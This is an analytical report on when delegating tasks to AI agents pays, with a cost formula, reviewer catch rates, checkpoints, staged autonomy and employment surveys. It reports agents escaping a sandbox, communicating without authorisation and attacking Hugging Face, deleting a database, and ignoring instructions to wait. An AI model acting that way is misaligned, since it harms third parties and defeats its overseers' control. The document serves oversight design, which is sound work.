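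Part of METR's judgment is now out of date. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for several days. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Their joint effort was larger than the word "small" suggests. But it doesn't show that the agents could have withstood a determined shutdown, so that part of the judgment may still hold.

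Nobody can say with much confidence how far the limits have moved since. If the length of verifiable tasks doubles every 3.6 months, it grew more than fourfold between March and November, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November report that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR has also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but neither review is a new test of rogue deployment. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), used only the company's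 internal report.

Even an accurate measurement of agents' limits would be only partly reassuring, because an agent can do harm without planning. The command that deleted Jason Lemkin's database, for example, required no plan. A company may also run the same agent thousands of times, so a harmful sequence of actions that usually fails may eventually work. A low success rate therefore matters much less when an agent needs to succeed only once than when an employee relies on it as an assistant.

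### Whether people delegate too much

The evidence on whether people hand over more than agents can manage is mixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, which suggests that most of these organisations supervised their agents closely.

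People supervise agents less closely where agents do the most work. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that agents often do so much, so quickly, that people can't supervise them in detail. He said companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The software company that doubled its pull requests also let more of them through without human review.

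Better agents don't necessarily reduce the number of accidents, because people use them more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

### A rule for handing over a task

For a single task, the choice comes down to whether delegating costs less on average than having a person do the work. Delegation pays if

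*A* + *R* + (1 − *p*) × [*cH* + (1 − *c*)*L*] < *H*

where

- *A* is the cost of running the agent;
- *R* is the cost of reviewing its work;
- *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds;
- *c* is the share of its failures that somebody catches;
- *H* is the cost of having a person do the task;
- *L* is the harm done by a failure that nobody catches.

The company always pays for the agent and the review. If the agent fails and somebody notices, a person does the task at a cost of *H*. If nobody notices the failure, the company bears the harm.

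Suppose a task would cost $400 in a person's time, while an agent would cost $20, plus $50 for review, and have a 66% chance of success. These inputs are illustrative but plausible. METR's curve implies that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on about 66% of four-hour tasks, and four hours at $100 an hour comes to $400.

| Harm of a missed failure | Share of failures caught | Average cost of delegating | Cheaper than $400? |
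|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 90% | $260 | Yes |
| $2,000 | 64% | $400 | Break-even |
| $2,000 | 50% | $478 | No |
| $20,000 | 97% | $400 | Break-even |
| $20,000 | 90% | $872 | No |

The agent is equally capable in every row, but delegation saves $140 a task with good review and loses $78 with poor review. When a missed failure costs $20,000, delegation loses money even if the reviewer catches nine failures in ten. The agent would have to succeed at least 86% of the time to break even with that reviewer.

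The rule ignores the chance that a reviewer rejects good work. If that happens to a fifth of the agent's successes and a person redoes them, the $260 rises to $313. More importantly, the rule ignores the mistakes people make when they do the work themselves. In the last row, delegation would become cheaper if a person working without review silently failed on more than about 3.4% of such tasks. An employer who demands near-perfection from an agent should therefore first find out how often its staff get the same work wrong. I suspect that many offices have never counted, and that their true value of *H* is higher than their payroll costs.

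### What human reviewers catch

A catch rate of 90% is well above what experiments on human reviewers have found. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the available checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

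Skill made a difference. The table applies the catch rates to the $400 task, with $2,000 of harm for each missed failure.

| Reviewer's Python skill | Silent defects fixed | Average cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (6 people) | 17% | $659 |
| Intermediate (23 people) | 39% | $537 |
| Advanced (7 people) | 57% | $439 |

None of the groups reached the 64% needed to break even. The groups were small, and the participants were reviewing code in a laboratory, with no stake in how it performed later. Participants who often used agents caught no more defects than those who rarely did.

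Doctors did no better in a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A clearer display may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's record of its actions missed small but important errors. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

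These are catch rates for errors that nothing pointed out. An agent that reports its own failures leaves fewer for the reviewer to find. If it flags a share *f* of its failures and the reviewer catches a share *s* of the rest, then

*c* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

With *s* at 39%, an agent has to flag about 41% of its failures for the $400 task to break even. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps, which would give a *c* of 81% and an average cost of $312. The average across all nine models was 26%, which would give a *c* of 55% and an average cost of $450. These estimates combine figures from different kinds of work and leave out false alarms, but they show that how often an agent reports its failures can determine whether it is worth using.

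### How attention declines

People who have just seen an agent fail seem to check more carefully, though not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across all tasks, participants caught about the same share of defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

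The benefit of feedback may last longer. After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the increase, but an employer could plausibly get a similar benefit by planting a few known errors in the work and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

As agents improve, reviewers will see fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people also tend to accept a system's suggestions, even wrong ones, and are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own.

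Asking for more approvals can therefore make an agent less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A filter sends the 20 most suspicious to a reviewer, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The reviewer has time to think and stops 90% of those 8, or about 7. If the reviewer has to check all 200 actions instead, they see all 10 dangerous ones but tire and stop only 30% of them, or 3. The result depends on how quickly the reviewer tires and how good the filter is.

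Some systems also need much more review than others of similar ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss that one system needs about a third more review.

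AI reviewers don't tire in the same way, but they don't automatically check the right amount either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs, with each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600). The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it didn't follow the pattern the calculation predicts.

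### Reversible and irreversible actions

If a missed failure costs no more than doing the task again, *L* equals *H* and review isn't worth paying for. Delegating the $400 task without review costs $156 on average. Delegation would save money even if the agent succeeded only 6% of the time, because a failed attempt costs only $20. A programmer whose tests will catch a bad fix before anyone uses it is close to this situation.

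Restoring a file or database doesn't always undo the effects of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats outside consequences as a separate kind of damage, because they can remain after the system is restored. A company can correct a wrong price on its website in a minute, but it may have to honour the orders that customers placed in the meantime. So an action is safely reversible only if somebody will notice a mistake before others act on it.

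Limiting an agent's access directly reduces *L*, the harm from a missed failure. Suppose letting the agent work on a copy of a database instead of the live one cuts *L* from $20,000 to $2,000. With a reviewer who catches 90% of failures, the average cost falls from $872 to $260. To match that through better review alone, the reviewer would have to catch 99.2% of failures for the same $50. Access limits also keep working when the reviewer is tired or away.

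They also matter because an agent can complete its task and still do something nobody allowed. The rule then needs another term, the probability of such an action multiplied by the damage. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew serious flags at a rate of 0.06%. If each flagged action did $100,000 of damage, the risk would add about $63 to the average cost of a task. At $1 million, it would add more than $600, which no saving on a $400 task could offset. Reviewing the agent's work can't prevent damage that happens before anyone reads the result.

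### Where to put checkpoints

At a checkpoint, the agent stops until somebody has checked its work. Suppose a task has ten equal stages and the agent has a 5% chance of making an error in each. Suppose also that an error spoils everything that follows until a person finds it and redoes the work since the previous check, and that the checks catch every error.

| When somebody checks | Number of checks | Average work redone |
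|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1 | 4.0 stages |
| Halfway and at the end | 2 | 2.3 stages |
| After every stage | 10 | 0.5 stages |

The check halfway saves about 1.75 stages of work. Each of the eight further checks saves only about 0.22 stages, and the extra checks would probably also make the reviewer less attentive. A few well-placed checkpoints are therefore better than many. The travel-planning experiments suggest putting one early, because many plans could no longer be fixed by the time the agent finished.

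A human check also belongs immediately before any action that can't be undone. If an agent is writing to 500 customers, it can draft every message without supervision, and a person can then inspect the list of recipients and a sample of the messages before any are sent. Reviewing the batch once lets the person decide carefully instead of rushing through 500 separate approvals. The scaffold has to block sending until the person approves, because some agents have ignored instructions to wait.

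### Giving an agent more autonomy in stages

Staged autonomy means that an agent starts under close supervision and gets more freedom as its record improves. Under the handover rule, delegating the $400 task without review pays only if the failure rate is below (*H* − *A*)/*L*. The last column gives the number of successes in a row the agent's record would need to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence.

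| Harm of a missed failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 19% | 15 |
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 157 |
| $200,000 | 0.19% | about 1,600 |

A team could collect 15 successes in a week, but it might never see 1,600 tasks of the same kind. When failures would be very damaging, a team can't realistically build a long enough record to justify removing review, and the company would do better to limit the agent's access.

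The trial also has to include thorough checking, or undetected failures will count as successes. An agent that fails 19% of tasks has a 4% chance of completing 15 in a row. If the reviewer catches 39% of its failures, the agent has a 31% chance of appearing to complete all 15.

An agent's track record applies only to the kind of work it covers. On the Remote Labor Index, a project's length was a poor predictor of whether an agent could do it, so ten successful short reports don't show that an agent can be trusted with a short animation. A new model should start again under closer supervision even if it is more capable, since OpenAI's paused model found a way out of a sandbox that had held its predecessors.

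### What employers have done

Large companies are using agents more widely, with little effect so far on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents beyond pilot projects, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. Time spent checking and redoing agents' work may be one reason, though the survey doesn't test this.

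About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey reported large gains from AI. Their organisations were more likely to have redesigned their workflows and to have decided when a person must check a model's output. Only 92 respondents were in this group, and well-run companies may be better both at adopting these practices and at gaining from AI, so the survey can't show that the practices caused the gains. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI.

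Job cuts have been less common than managers predicted. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% said it had contributed to a reduction, and two thirds reported little or no change. For the coming year, 39% expect a reduction. If they overestimate by the same proportion as last year's respondents, about 17% will see one, but agents have improved a great deal since then, so the same error may not recur.

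A more representative survey found even less change. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of firms used AI, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI on average to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

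Firms' forecasts varied widely around the average. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of the same study, reports that roughly 60% of firms expected no effect, about 15% expected a cut of less than 5%, and around 5% expected a larger cut. The forecasts also leave out jobs at firms that don't exist yet. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 750 executives, found that larger companies expected to cut staff while smaller ones expected modest growth. It also found that routine clerical work was declining and relative demand for skilled technical staff was rising.

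### The disagreement about young workers

Even if the overall effects are small, they could be large for people starting their careers, who often do the well-defined tasks that agents handle best. Yotzov and colleagues cite two findings from 2025 that seem to conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated from American payroll data that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16%. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024.

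The two studies measured different things. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 16% fall in their numbers reduces its total employment by 1.3%, which could easily go unnoticed in an average over all ages. The American figure is also relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it would grow if that employment rose while young programmers' employment stayed the same. Danish employers may have reacted later or differently, and chatbots in 2024 could do far less than today's agents.

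The American estimate controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so the decline can't be explained by young people in exposed jobs happening to work for struggling companies. It doesn't rule out a shock that hit junior programmers in particular. So the decline is reasonable evidence that something has changed for young workers in these jobs, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible for all of it.

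AI can reduce demand for some kinds of freelance work while raising it for others. Teutloff and colleagues found that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24%. Writers and translators can't quickly switch to programming, so the added demand there does little for those who lose work.
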